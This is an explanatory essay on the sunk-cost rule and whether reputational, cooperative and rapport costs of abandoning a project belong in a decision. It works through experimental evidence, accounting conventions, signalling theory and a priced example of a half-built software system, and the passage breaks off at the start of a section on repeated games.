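# Should the social and reputational costs of changing course count in a decision, and does that replace the sunk-cost rule?

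## Sunk costs, future costs and the price of changing one's mind

A sunk cost is a cost that someone has already incurred and cannot recover. The price of a non-refundable concert ticket is sunk once the buyer has paid it, and so is a year of training for a job that the trainee turns out to dislike. Economics and business courses teach the sunk-cost rule, which is to ignore such costs and compare only the future costs and benefits of each option. Letting sunk costs influence the decision is called the sunk-cost fallacy. The usual examples are people who sit through a bad film because they paid for it, and governments that keep funding a doomed aircraft because they have already spent so much on it.

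The sunk-cost rule is simple when one person is deciding whether to use a ticket. Inside an organisation, dropping a project also disappoints the people who supported it, and they may think less of whoever dropped it or help that person less the next time. These losses come after the decision, so they seem to count under the rule. But they exist only because of what happened before the decision, so counting them can seem like a way of letting the past affect it after all. Whether they should count depends partly on what the basic terms mean.

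A future cost, unlike a sunk cost, depends on the choice made now. It is also called an avoidable cost, because at least one option avoids it. Whether a cost is sunk does not depend on when it is paid. A firm that has signed a two-year lease with no way out has not yet paid next spring's rent, but it owes that rent whatever it does, so the rent is as sunk as last spring's. A firm that paid £1,000 for a machine yesterday and can sell it today for £700 has sunk only £300.

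Philosophers often speak of "honouring" sunk costs, a term that leaves open whether doing so is a mistake. In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, Ryan Doody says that a person honours sunk costs when they choose one option over another but, holding all else fixed, would have chosen the other way had they sunk nothing. In his example, someone buys a $100 ticket to *La Traviata* in advance but, on the night, would rather stay at home. They would stay at home if they had found the ticket in the street, but they go because they paid for it.

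The test depends on "holding all else fixed". Suppose the ticket holder still wants to see the opera, but without the ticket would have had to pay $1,000 at the door, which is more than they would spend. They go, and they would have stayed in had they not bought the ticket, yet they are clearly not honouring a sunk cost. The test gives the right answer because it removes only the earlier payment and leaves tonight's choice unchanged, with the ticket in hand and nothing to pay at the door.

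Doody raises a harder case in a footnote. Some people reliably feel guilty when they waste a ticket they bought, but would feel no guilt about wasting one they found. The test alone does not settle whether to hold this guilt fixed when we imagine the payment away. The guilt is still to come, which is a reason to hold it fixed, but it would not arise without the payment, which is a reason to remove it too.

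### Do people break the rule?

The standard evidence that sunk costs influence people's decisions comes from Arkes and Blumer's *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), which reports a field experiment at Ohio University's theatre during its 1982–83 season. The first sixty people who came to the window for a season ticket were randomly sold one at the full price of $15, at $2 off or at $7 off, and the seller explained the discounts as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who were buying as couples, since couples decide together whether to go out, and tracked the other 54 buyers' attendance with colour-coded ticket stubs. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 for those with $2 off and 3.29 for those with $7 off. The tickets were the same and the prices were assigned at random, so the groups should have attended equally often if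 buyers had followed the sunk-cost rule. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed significantly.

This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Price made no significant difference in the overall analysis, which covered all three groups and both halves of the season. A significant difference appears only in the planned comparisons for the first half, which used a one-tailed test. Such a test looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, so it is easier to pass. Another possible explanation is that the people with discounts expected less of the plays, since buyers may take a higher price as a sign of better quality, as the economists Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) argue in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*.

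Arkes and Blumer's other well-known study was a questionnaire. Students imagined being president of an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar cannot detect. With the project 90 per cent complete, another firm starts selling such a plane, and theirs is much faster and far more economical. The students were asked whether the company should spend the last 10 per cent of the research funds to finish its plane, and 41 of 48 said yes. A different group of 60 read about the same rival plane, but their company had no project under way, and an employee suggests using the last $1 million of research money to develop one. Only ten said yes. The second group might have said no because a $1 million plane sounds shoddy, so Arkes and Blumer asked the question again with $10 million. Again ten said yes and fifty said no.

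Even with that control, the comparison does not meet Doody's test. The first group could get a $10 million plane for roughly another $1 million, while the other two groups had to choose whether to pay $1 million for a $1 million plane or $10 million for a $10 million one. Some of the gap between 85 and 17 per cent may therefore come from the low cost of finishing, which is a good reason to carry on.

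Arkes and Blumer put the behaviour down to a desire not to appear wasteful. Appearing wasteful implies an audience, but one of their clearest demonstrations has none. They asked 89 students to imagine having heated two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and having to throw one away because a friend had cancelled. Two students would eat the $3 dinner, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and 66 had no preference. The 21 were not moved by what colleagues would think of them. Responsibility made some difference in the plane story. When the project belonged to a company described from outside, 37 of 58 students would finish it, a smaller share than among those who imagined themselves in charge. Studying economics made no difference in another scenario, where about a third of students chose a $100 ski trip over a $50 one that they expected to enjoy more, whether or not they had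 studied the subject.

Later work supports the effect fairly well for imagined choices. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, retested thirteen psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten held up consistently, including a sunk-cost scenario in which people say how likely they are to go and see their favourite football team on a freezing day, with a ticket they either paid for or received free. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, asked 821 Americans to choose between developing a rocket engine and a solar-powered pump for a competition in which last year's winner had also worked on a rocket engine. Both projects needed the same resources to finish, which removes the main flaw in the plane study. Among people who imagined they had already spent money on the engine, 31.0 per cent chose it, against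 10.9 per cent of those with nothing invested. For time already spent, the figures were 34.5 and 7.1 per cent.

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) pooled about a hundred results in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* and found an average effect of half a standard deviation, with very wide variation between studies. In decisions about whether to use something already bought, the effect faded with time, as it did among the theatregoers. In decisions about whether to keep funding a project, a long delay was associated with a stronger effect. Software projects may be especially prone to the effect. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combines twenty experiments, in which the effect was large, and larger for projects involving information technology.

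People dependably honour sunk costs when they imagine a choice, but much less so in several settings where they bear the cost themselves. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues sold 1,806 people online a ticket to a paid counting task, then drew the price at random from $0.50, $1.50 and $2.50. Buyers knew the possible prices in advance, so they could learn nothing about quality from the price they drew. Paying $2 more kept people at the task 1.1 minutes longer, against an average of about 14 minutes. That is 0.09 of a standard deviation, at the edge of statistical significance. The same researchers then varied how long YouTube viewers had to wait before they could skip an advertisement, and found no overall effect on how long people watched. Earlier field trials with water purifiers, mosquito nets and tutoring had also found no sunk-cost effect, though one in Ecuador found better attendance at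 schools where pupils had to pay for their uniforms. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) found no standard sunk-cost bias in a two-stage investment experiment either.

### What changing course costs among other people

In the theatre, opera and TV dinner examples, nobody else has much of a stake in whether the person carries on, but at work somebody usually does. A decision maker's observers are the superiors, colleagues or partners who judge that person by what they can see. The social costs of changing course are the losses that result from observers' reactions when the decision maker abandons or reverses something.

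Reputation is what observers infer about the decision maker's judgement. Suppose a purchasing manager persuades the board to move to a new supplier and, eight months later, asks to move back. The manager may have an excellent reason, such as a price rise that nobody could have foreseen. But the board did not follow the market and saw only a recommendation and its withdrawal, so it may get a second opinion on the manager's next recommendation. Doody describes something similar when writing about a person's reputation as a "desirable teammate".

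Changing course can reduce cooperation, the help that other people give or withhold. Suppose an engineer gives up several weekends for a product, and the manager in charge cancels it. The engineer may decline the manager's next request for a favour, even without thinking that the cancellation was wrong or that the manager is a poor judge of products. Seeing their work come to nothing once is enough to make people slower to offer it again.

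Rapport, the ease of working together, is harder to see from outside. For example, two heads of department might settle most things in a five-minute call until one pulls out of a scheme they had planned together. From then on, they put everything in writing and copy in their superiors. They still agree to each other's requests, but the work takes longer and both enjoy it less.

None of these losses is certain. Some observers think better of a person who admits a mistake, and a manager can also lose standing by clinging to a failing project. How large the losses are and how to value them are separate questions from what kind of cost they are.

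### The half-built system

A manager has spent £600,000 on an in-house software system. Nobody else would buy it half-built, so the whole sum is sunk. Finishing it will cost £300,000 more and yield £400,000 of value to the organisation. A rival product now on the market costs £150,000 and yields the same value.

| Option | Still to pay | Value | Net, from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the in-house system | £300,000 | £400,000 | £100,000 |
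| Buy the rival product | £150,000 | £400,000 | £250,000 |

The £600,000 cannot be recovered under either option, so it favours neither. If the manager counts only the project's future costs and benefits, switching gains £150,000, and under the sunk-cost rule the manager should buy the rival product.

But the manager's colleagues and superiors backed the in-house system. If she drops it, the director who approved the budget may trust her next estimate less. The colleagues who argued for it will have to explain themselves to their own teams, and may be less willing to support her again. She can avoid all of this, at least for now, by spending the £300,000.

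Doody's test is hard to apply to social costs. Suppose the half-built system had come to her free, from another organisation that was closing down, and needed the same £300,000 to finish. She would buy the rival product. If she nevertheless finishes the system she paid for, and her reason is the £600,000 already spent, she is honouring a sunk cost. But her reason might instead be how her colleagues would react. Nobody backed the free system, so nobody would mind if she dropped it, and the two situations now differ in more than the money. As with the guilt over the wasted ticket, it is unclear whether to hold the colleagues' reaction fixed or to remove it with the rest of the history. Losing her standing looks like a future cost, because she still has it and what she does next will determine whether she keeps it. However, she would have no such standing to lose if she had not made the original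 investment and gathered support for it. The test therefore doesn't settle whether the social losses from switching are part of the sunk cost or new costs.

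## The case for a separate sunk-cost rule

The £600,000 already spent does not change the comparison between the options, however the social losses are classified. From today, finishing the in-house system is worth £100,000 and buying the rival product is worth £250,000. If the manager includes the money already spent, those figures become −£500,000 and −£350,000, but buying is still better by £150,000 because she has subtracted the same sum from each.

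The result does not depend on the amounts. Let V₁ and V₂ be what two options are worth from today, and let S be the sum she has spent and cannot recover. If she includes S, the options are worth V₁ − S and V₂ − S. The difference between them is (V₁ − S) − (V₂ − S) = V₁ − V₂, so she would face the same decision whether she had spent £6 or £6 million.

Subtracting S from every option therefore gives the right answer, as does ignoring it, but subtracting it from only one option is a mistake. A colleague might tell the manager that buying the rival product means losing £600,000, while finishing would at least give them something to show for it. That would make buying worth −£350,000 and leave finishing at £100,000, so finishing would appear better by £450,000. But the £600,000 is gone either way, and what they would have to show for it is the system's £400,000 of value, which the manager has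 already counted. Leaving sunk costs out altogether is the simplest way to avoid this error.

### When past spending does matter

The proof works only if the past cost is subtracted equally from every option. Suppose a buyer offers £200,000 for the half-built system. The manager gets that money only if she switches, so switching is now worth £450,000, and only £400,000 of her spending is sunk.

Past spending can also remove options. If the manager has only £250,000 left in her budget, she cannot finish the system if doing so costs more than that, however good the case for finishing.

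The proof also assumes that a pound matters equally to rich and poor. Suppose instead that a business owner with £700,000 values money by its square root, so that each extra pound matters less the more she has. She can have £100,000 for certain or an even chance of £220,000 or nothing. In thousands of pounds, the certain option is worth √800, or 28.3, to her and the gamble is worth the average of √920 and √700, or 28.4, so she gambles. If she has already lost £600,000 on a failed project, the certain option is worth √200, or 14.1, and the gamble is worth the average of √320 and √100, or 13.9. She now takes the certain £100,000, so the sunk loss has reasonably changed her choice.

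Money already spent can be evidence too. If the £600,000 was originally meant to pay for the whole system, the manager has reason to doubt that another £300,000 will finish it. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that responding to sunk costs is often rational, because people can learn from them, have less money and time left, or care about their reputation. O'Brien and Folta (2009) object that a finance textbook that compares sunk costs to spilled milk leaves out the value of keeping options open. A firm that stays in a struggling industry can still profit if the industry improves.

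Defenders of the sunk-cost rule can accept all of this, because in each case the past matters only through what the person now owns, can still do or has learned. In *Sunk Costs*, the philosopher Robert Bass illustrates the point with two couples driving to a resort, though he goes on to dispute the rule. One couple has paid a non-refundable $100 deposit, while the other has paid nothing but started out with $100 less. Halfway there, both realise they would have a better weekend at home. They have the same money, prospects and preferences, so if only those things matter, the deposit gives the first couple no further reason to drive on, and both couples should turn back.

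### Treating the rest of the decision as the whole

Decision theorists call the general principle separability. They draw a decision as a tree, with a branch for each choice a person might make and each way chance might turn out. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, define separability by cutting the tree at the point the person has reached. The person should then choose as if the remaining branches were the whole problem. The manager's remaining tree has two branches, worth £100,000 and £250,000, and the £600,000 is in the part that was cut off.

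Separability goes further than cancellation, because it also covers risks that a person ran and survived. The economist Mark Machina challenged this part of it. Suppose someone has a 25 per cent chance of getting to choose between £8 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £14. At the start, they face a choice between a 25 per cent chance of £8 and a 20 per cent chance of £14, and many people prefer the £14. Yet many of the same people take the certain £8 when there is no first stage to get through. Machina argued that someone with both preferences who gets past the first stage will go for the £14, as they would have wanted at the start. Their choice would then be affected by a risk that is over.

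Cubitt and colleagues tested this with 377 people and real money. Of the 48 who chose straight away, 56 per cent took the risky option, compared with 50 per cent of the 96 who had first survived one or more risks. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction to Machina's prediction. Only four of these 144 people mentioned anything that had happened earlier when they explained their choice. However, the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points, and the people who had survived earlier risks had been lucky, whereas someone with a sunk cost has lost money.

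Whether people ought to obey separability is a harder question. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes Frieda, an agent with similar attitudes to risk. At each choice, she treats the rest of the problem as if it were the whole problem, so she ends up with a gamble she would have turned down at the start. The paper argues that if she values gambles only for their outcomes, she can avoid this without giving up her attitudes to risk. To do so, she has to stop treating the rest of the problem as the whole.

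That weakens separability as a universal principle, but it gives little help to people who want to honour sunk costs. In *Sunk Costs*, Brian Weatherson (2004) distinguishes choosing a plan and sticking to it from later using past costs as a reason. He writes that many critics of the standard theory sometimes recommend sticking to a plan, but few recommend sunk-cost reasoning. For example, had the manager planned for every possibility at the start, she would have planned to switch if a product as good as hers came on the market for half the cost of finishing, so sticking to that plan means buying the rival product.

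### What accountants leave out

Management accountants include the sunk-cost rule in a broader convention about which costs are relevant to a decision. The Open University's *Relevant cash flows and sunk costs*, part of an accounting course, requires a relevant cost to be a future cash flow that changes as a result of the decision. The practical test in *Relevant costs*, from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, is whether the decision would change the amounts on the company's bank statement.

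The three conditions can be applied to the half-built system, with some details added.

| Item | In the future? | Differs between options? | Company cash? | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £600,000 already spent | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rent on a server room the firm cannot give up | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| £300,000 to finish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing off the half-built system in the accounts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
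| Overtime because colleagues help less after a switch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The director's lower trust in the manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The director's trust passes both of the tests that a sunk cost fails, so the sunk-cost rule does not forbid counting reputation. The cash-flow condition excludes the trust. ACCA and the Open University both explain that condition by the need to keep out depreciation and other accounting entries that move no money. The condition still allows some effects of lost goodwill to count, such as the overtime, which would appear on the bank statement, but it leaves out any loss that nobody can trace to a payment.

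The sunk-cost rule is compatible with either a narrow or a wide list of costs, and UK public-sector appraisal combines it with a wide one. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, forbids officials to include sunk costs. It also tells them to consider harms that involve no cash to a public body, such as greenhouse gas emissions, and to describe in words any significant harm that they can neither price nor count. The guidance calls all of these "social costs", meaning costs to anyone in UK society, a much broader category than the social costs of changing course. An official could in principle record that cancelling a railway would make local councils less willing to cooperate on the next one.

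### Why keep the rule separate?

If the sunk-cost rule follows from comparing future costs and benefits, a careful person doesn't need it as a separate instruction. Its defenders are mostly thinking of less careful people. Davis (2005), in *Return The "Sunk Costs Are Sunk" Concept To Principles Of Economics Textbooks*, accepts that the rule derives from the basic principle of weighing an action's additional costs and benefits. But he wants students to learn it separately because parents and friends have taught them the opposite with sayings such as "Finish what you start!" and "Don't be a quitter!" Some of his evidence is poor. For example, he blames neglect of the rule for Motorola's decision to stick with analogue phones, but the engineer he quotes was simply wrong about what customers would want.

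The rule is easy to state and to remember. *Do you think like an economist?*, a newspaper column by the psychologist Richard Nisbett (2015), reduces it to asking whether you would still eat the stroganoff if you hadn't waited hours for it, or buy a basketball ticket if you hadn't already paid for one. But the ticket question is wrong because it takes away the ticket along with the payment, a mistake that Doody's test avoids. Applied to projects, Nisbett's version would lead managers to abandon systems that are nearly finished and cheap to complete because they would not start them again from scratch.

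Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990), in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, found that brief training in cost-benefit rules affected both the reasoning and the reported behaviour of randomly chosen people. But Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, describe the reductions in honouring sunk costs after training as short-term, typically lasting a few weeks. An organisation that wants a lasting effect probably has to put the sunk-cost rule into its procedures and check that people follow it.

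A separate sunk-cost rule is most useful for checking decisions. By the end of 2019, for example, the British government had spent £7.5 billion, in 2015 prices, on the high-speed railway HS2. According to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*, a parliamentarian asked why the business case had treated this spending as sunk, whether that complied with the Green Book, and what the ratio of benefits to costs would be with the money included. The department replied that not all of it was sunk, because the government could recover land and property costs if it did not build the line. An outsider can challenge a claim like that by finding out what the land would sell for. When the government reconsidered the first phase in *Continuing investment in HS2 Phase 1* (2023), it compared continuing with stopping all construction. It left out sunk costs but included the cost of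 cancelling the work and restoring the sites.

No comparable check exists for a manager's claim that switching would damage relations with colleagues. In the software example, she could reverse the decision by estimating the damage at more than £150,000, and nobody else could show that the figure should have been £50,000. By contrast, others can check the price of the rival product against a quotation. Whether people in her position inflate such estimates is an empirical question, but defenders of the rule would rather not depend on the answer.

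The rule also blocks probably the most common excuse for carrying on, which is that stopping would waste what has already been spent. The Open University course warns that the people responsible for earlier spending may push for more to avoid criticism. It also describes a common political tactic of spending as much as possible early, so that supporters can later tell objectors not to waste the money. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before protesters could challenge the licence.

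The rule gives only partial protection against this tactic. Each pound spent on a project usually reduces the cost of finishing it, while the expected benefits stay the same. A power station that was never worth building may therefore be worth completing once it is 90 per cent built, even to someone who ignores the money already spent. The executive can no longer argue that stopping would waste that money, but may still get the project finished by building quickly.

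Another reason to keep the calculation narrow is that the money belongs to the organisation, while much of the reputation belongs to the manager. If her next promotion depends on the in-house system, dropping it would be a real future loss to her, but the firm's owners have no reason to spend £150,000 to prevent that loss. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, 1989) uses a formal model to show how a manager's wish to build a reputation can distort decisions when the manager has private information. Counting only the firm's cash keeps that wish out of the calculation, but it also leaves out losses of cooperation that hurt the firm without ever leading to an identifiable payment.

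None of these arguments depends on denying that reputational losses are real. Bass explains why the standard theory of rational choice excludes sunk costs, but writes that the likely effects on reputation "may certainly be included". In a comment on Weatherson's post, the economist John Quiggin noted that economists had debated for a couple of decades whether some apparently sunk costs are really investments in "reputational capital", and had taken every possible view. McAfee and colleagues include reputation among the things that can make it rational to respond to past spending. Economists who defend the sunk-cost rule can therefore agree that the manager's loss of standing with her colleagues is a future cost, but still object to entering it in the firm's accounts or letting her decide how large it is.

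## The case for one calculation that includes social costs

If the manager's loss of standing is a future cost, the simplest approach is to add it to the others. On this view, she needs one comparison of her options that covers all future costs and benefits, from the price of the rival product to whether colleagues will help her next spring. She doesn't need a separate rule about the past, because past spending doesn't affect this comparison.

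The earlier proof extends to social costs. Let R₁ be the social cost of switching and R₂ the social cost of continuing. The money already spent still cancels, so she should switch if the gain from switching, £150,000 in the software example, is greater than R₁ − R₂. That difference is how much more she would lose through other people's reactions by dropping the system than by finishing it.

The amount spent can still affect R₁. Colleagues will probably mind the end of a £600,000 project more than the end of a £6,000 one, so the social cost of switching may grow with the sum. Counting their reaction is different from counting the £600,000, because finishing would avoid the reaction but would not bring back the money. The difficulty with Doody's test also becomes less pressing. Whether we hold the colleagues' reaction fixed when we imagine that the payment was never made affects whether she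 is honouring a sunk cost, but not what she should do. To decide that, she needs to know only whether the reaction lies ahead and whether it differs between her options.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an online essay that reviews the research, makes a similar point about a textbook case. Someone who has repeatedly chosen an option that pays $6 can now choose one that pays $10. People who stay with the $6 look as if they are making a mistake, but they may be responding as if their tribe would condemn them for disloyalty if they took the $10. Nobody in a laboratory will actually shun a student for that, but the manager has real colleagues, and an analyst who lists only the money leaves out their reaction.

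### How past spending changes what lies ahead

McAfee and colleagues' reasons for responding to past spending are information, reputation, and limits of money and time. They explain these reasons more fully in a 2007 working-paper version. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* reproduces much of that version.

Past spending can be a reason to continue or to stop, depending on whether it has raised or lowered the hazard, the chance that the next pound will finish the job given that the earlier pounds have not. Someone looking for a key that is equally likely to be in any of five drawers has a one in five chance with the first. Each empty drawer raises the chance that the next one holds the key, and if the first four are empty, it must be in the fifth. In oil drilling, each failure can lower the chance of success. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a field holds oil, and that a well in a field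 with oil strikes it half the time. The first well has a 25 per cent chance of success. After one dry well the next has a 17 per cent chance, and after two it has 10 per cent. McAfee and colleagues point out that the size of the past investment is irrelevant only when the hazard is exactly constant.

A large loss can also be a sign that a project's returns vary a great deal, and the more they vary, the more it is worth keeping the project going in case they improve. McAfee and colleagues apply this to American nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, when utility managers were slow to give up on plants that looked unprofitable. State regulators reviewed the spending and refused to let many companies recover their construction costs because they judged the projects mismanaged. But energy prices were swinging widely, and a company that closed a reactor had to dismantle or entomb it and would have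 paid heavily to start again. McAfee and colleagues think this may partly explain the managers' reluctance. Showing that the regulators were wrong would require an estimate of what the option to continue was worth.

*Mnemonomics* (2011) argues that past spending can be useful information when memory is limited. Someone who has forgotten why they started a project may still know what they paid, and a large payment suggests that they once had good reasons. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) identifies a limit to this explanation. If the cost rose unexpectedly after the person decided to invest, the rise is unrelated to anything they knew when they decided. So if the manager had planned to spend £400,000 and overran by £200,000, only the £400,000 is evidence of her original confidence.

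A limited budget can be a reason to continue a project as well as to stop one. Suppose a firm has £200,000 left. It can finish its current project for £150,000, or start a better one that costs £250,000. With a full budget it would have chosen the better one, but now it can't afford it. Borrowing would solve the problem, but McAfee and colleagues cite evidence that borrowing funds only a small fraction of business investment. Limited time can also favour continuing. A chemist two years from retirement has less time to make up for the effort of learning a new technique than one with twenty years to go, and is right to be slower to switch.

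Reputation here can mean a reputation for ability or a reputation for seeing things through. A manager who abandons a project reveals that she chose badly, so she may put in more money to hide it. McAfee and colleagues think this concern about ability is especially useful for explaining how politicians behave. A reputation for seeing things through matters in a team, where how hard each person is willing to work depends on what they expect from the others. People will work harder from the start for someone known to finish. McAfee and colleagues conclude that a reputation for "throwing good money after bad" can solve a coordination problem.

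McAfee and colleagues give a marriage and a price-fixing cartel as examples of failed coordination. A spouse who loses faith in the marriage invests less in it, which makes it more likely to fail. If one cartel member seems likely to confess in exchange for immunity, the others may race to confess first, since only the first gets it. In a simple two-period model, McAfee and colleagues show that even a slight chance of one partner leaving harms both, and that both would do better if they could rule it out in advance, provided that leaving damages a person's reputation enough.

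Both kinds of reputation belong in the single calculation, but the argument for counting a reputation for reliability applies to fewer decisions than it may seem to. Colleagues value a manager who doesn't walk away when a project gets difficult, but they may value her less if she keeps them working on a system that everyone knows is inferior. She should therefore count only the trust she would lose by dropping this project for this reason, not the whole value of being reliable.

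McAfee and colleagues also offer historical examples, which are weaker. Columbus sailed on when many of his crew wanted to turn back, and Jeff Bezos did not give up when Amazon's losses reached $1.4 billion in 2001. These cases show that persistence sometimes succeeds, but to show that it is worthwhile on average, one would also need to know about the people who persisted and failed.

### Costs that fall only on people who back out

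A public commitment is a past act that creates a future cost. Political scientists have studied this closely because governments often need to convince one another that they mean what they say. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to do this. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or they can tie their hands by making a public threat or promise that voters at home will punish them for abandoning. Tying hands creates a cost only if the commitment is tested and the leader backs down.

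Only the second method changes what the leader has reason to do next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which applies the distinction to rivalry between states, shows that a sunk cost does little to bind anyone. An aggressive state can incur the cost to look peaceful and then attack anyway, because the cost is the same either way.

The manager has done both. She sank £600,000, and she tied her hands by telling the board that the system would be running by the autumn. The spending and the announcement are both in the past, but the board's reaction if she withdraws the announcement is still to come.

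Fearon's two types differ both in when the person bears the cost and in whether its size depends on what they do next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, separates these two properties, which gives four types of cost. All four can occur in the software project.

| | Same whatever she does next | Depends on what she does next |
|---|---|---|
| Already paid | Sunk cost: the £600,000 | Reducible cost: a deposit that a contractor will return only if the system goes live |
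| Still to pay | Instalment cost: rent on a server room she cannot give up | Tied-hands cost: the standing she loses if she drops the system |

Only the right-hand column matters for her decision, but it is easy to go by the rows instead. Someone who remembers the sunk-cost rule as "ignore what you have already paid" will wrongly ignore the deposit, which finishing would recover, and wrongly count the rent.

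One act can produce more than one type of cost. Slantchev (2005) observes in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising an army both sinks costs, because the government pays for it whatever the outcome, and ties hands, because it raises the chance of winning if war comes. Spending on the software system had two similar effects. The money is gone, but it bought a half-built system that now needs only £300,000 to finish.

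The distinction matters for the best-known example of the sunk-cost fallacy, also called the Concorde fallacy after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together. According to *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the British government privately regarded Concorde as a commercial disaster and almost cancelled it, but political and legal obstacles prevented either government from pulling out. If so, the governments were at least partly responding to the cost of leaving. Whether they were right to stay depends on whether leaving would have cost more than the losses still to come.

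People often have good reasons to tie their hands by making it costly to back down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Suppose the manager thought at the start that there was a one in ten chance that she would want to drop the system, and that doing so after a public promise would cost her £100,000 in lost standing. The expected cost of the promise was then £10,000, which may have been worth paying for the weekends that colleagues gave up because they believed her. But now that she does want to drop the system, the cost is £100,000. She could have avoided it by promising less, but it is too late for that now.

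### Pricing the half-built system

Suppose the manager bears every cost and receives every gain, so she can add them together. In most organisations, the firm would gain the £150,000 while she would lose standing, which complicates the decision. The figures are invented to show the method.

The first cost is to her reputation. She hopes for a promotion worth £200,000 to her. If she finishes the system, she has a 20 per cent chance of missing the promotion for other reasons. If she drops the system, that chance rises to 50 per cent. The reputational cost of switching is the 30-point increase multiplied by £200,000, or £60,000.

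The loss of cooperation takes longer to work out because it would happen gradually. Colleagues now give her help that would otherwise cost her £5,000 a quarter, and they would stop next quarter if she dropped the system. Help that comes later is worth less to her today, so economists multiply its value by a discount factor, a number below one, once for every period of waiting. *Repeated Games*, an MIT lecture by Sadler, gives the factor as 1/(1 + r), where r is the interest rate. With a discount factor of 0.95 a quarter, next quarter's help is worth £4,750 today and the following quarter's about £4,510. If colleagues withhold their help for four quarters, her loss is worth about £17,600 today.

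If they never help her again, she loses an endless series of shrinking amounts with a finite total, X. Multiplying X by 0.95 turns each amount into the next one in the series, which leaves X without its first term, so 0.95X = X − £4,750 and X = £95,000. In general, losing s in every future period costs s × d/(1 − d) today, where d is the discount factor. When d is 0.95, that is 19s.

A discount factor of 0.95 a quarter corresponds to an interest rate of about 23 per cent a year, which would be high if it reflected only the delay. But it also reflects the chance that colleagues leave, which would end their help whatever she decides. If she discounts money by 1 per cent a quarter, and there is a 4 per cent chance each quarter that she and her colleagues will stop working together for an unrelated reason, the combined factor is 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.95.

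Finally, suppose repairing rapport would take £10,000 worth of her time, mostly in extra meetings with the other head of department until they can settle things by phone again.

| | Colleagues never help again | Colleagues help again after four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Lost help | £95,000 | £17,600 |
| Repairing rapport | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Social costs of switching | £165,000 | £87,600 |
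| Gain from switching | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| Better choice so far | Finish, by £15,000 | Switch, by £62,400 |

The choice therefore depends on how long the resentment lasts. The table includes neither the £600,000 nor a rule for leaving it out.

The table still leaves out the social cost of finishing the system. If she finishes it, she will be running a system that cost twice as much to complete as a rival product that does the same job. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the board later compares the two, and that this would cost her £100,000 in lost prospects. Finishing then has a social cost of £20,000, which reduces the extra social cost of switching from £165,000 to £145,000. Switching is now better by £5,000 even if her colleagues never forgive her, and by £82,400 if they forgive her after a year.

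A margin of £5,000 is too small to decide between the options. A discount factor of 0.96 instead of 0.95 would raise the cost of permanently losing help to £120,000 and make finishing better by £20,000. The answer is much firmer if the loss is temporary, so she needs to find out how long her colleagues are likely to hold a grudge.

### Ways to get the sum wrong

A manager who wants to finish can easily overstate the social costs of switching without inventing any, for example by counting the same loss twice. Suppose 10 of the 30 extra points of promotion risk arise because her later projects would run late without her colleagues' help. She can either pay £5,000 a quarter to replace the help and keep the projects on time, or let them run late. She will not suffer both losses in full, so £20,000 should be subtracted from the £165,000. A cruder version is to enter the £600,000 under another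 name, by saying that the director will hold her responsible for a loss of that size. Perhaps the director will, but her own loss would be the promotion, which she has already counted.

Counting the costs of only one option is a harder mistake to notice, because the costs of switching are usually immediate and easy to picture. Finishing also has costs, including the £20,000 risk of exposure and, possibly, the annoyance of colleagues who have to give up more weekends to a system they know is second best. The same mistake can occur within a single figure. If she multiplied the £200,000 promotion by the whole 50 per cent chance of losing it, she would get £100,000 instead of £60,000, because she would be including the 20 per cent risk she faces anyway.

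Treating a temporary loss as permanent makes the largest difference in this example, adding more than £77,000. Resentment feels permanent when people imagine it in advance. But even without the risk of exposure, colleagues would have to refuse to help for about nine years before finishing became the better choice. Some resentments last that long, especially between people whose careers suffered, so she can't assume that everyone's resentment will fade within a year. She can ask what happened after earlier cancellations in the same organisation.

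The last mistake is to compare finishing with the clumsiest way of switching, when the calculation should use the cost of switching as well as she can. Suppose she spends £3,000 worth of time explaining to the board that the rival product did not exist when she proposed the system, and that this saves her £30,000 by cutting the chance of losing the promotion from 50 to 35 per cent. The social costs of switching then fall from £165,000 to £138,000, which is less than the £150,000 gain even if her colleagues never help her again. Reasons plausibly matter to observers. In a survey experiment on presidents who reversed their positions, *Backing Out or Backing In* traced some of the difference in penalties to how the public treated new information. She could also ask the engineers who built the old system to lead the move to the new one.

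### Why colleagues' help depends on the future

The £95,000 figure is based on the assumption that colleagues will withdraw their help if a project is cancelled. Game theorists use repeated games, in which the same people face the same choice again and again, to explain why help might depend on such a threat. For example, someone who would cheat a stranger may deal fairly with someone they expect to deal with again.

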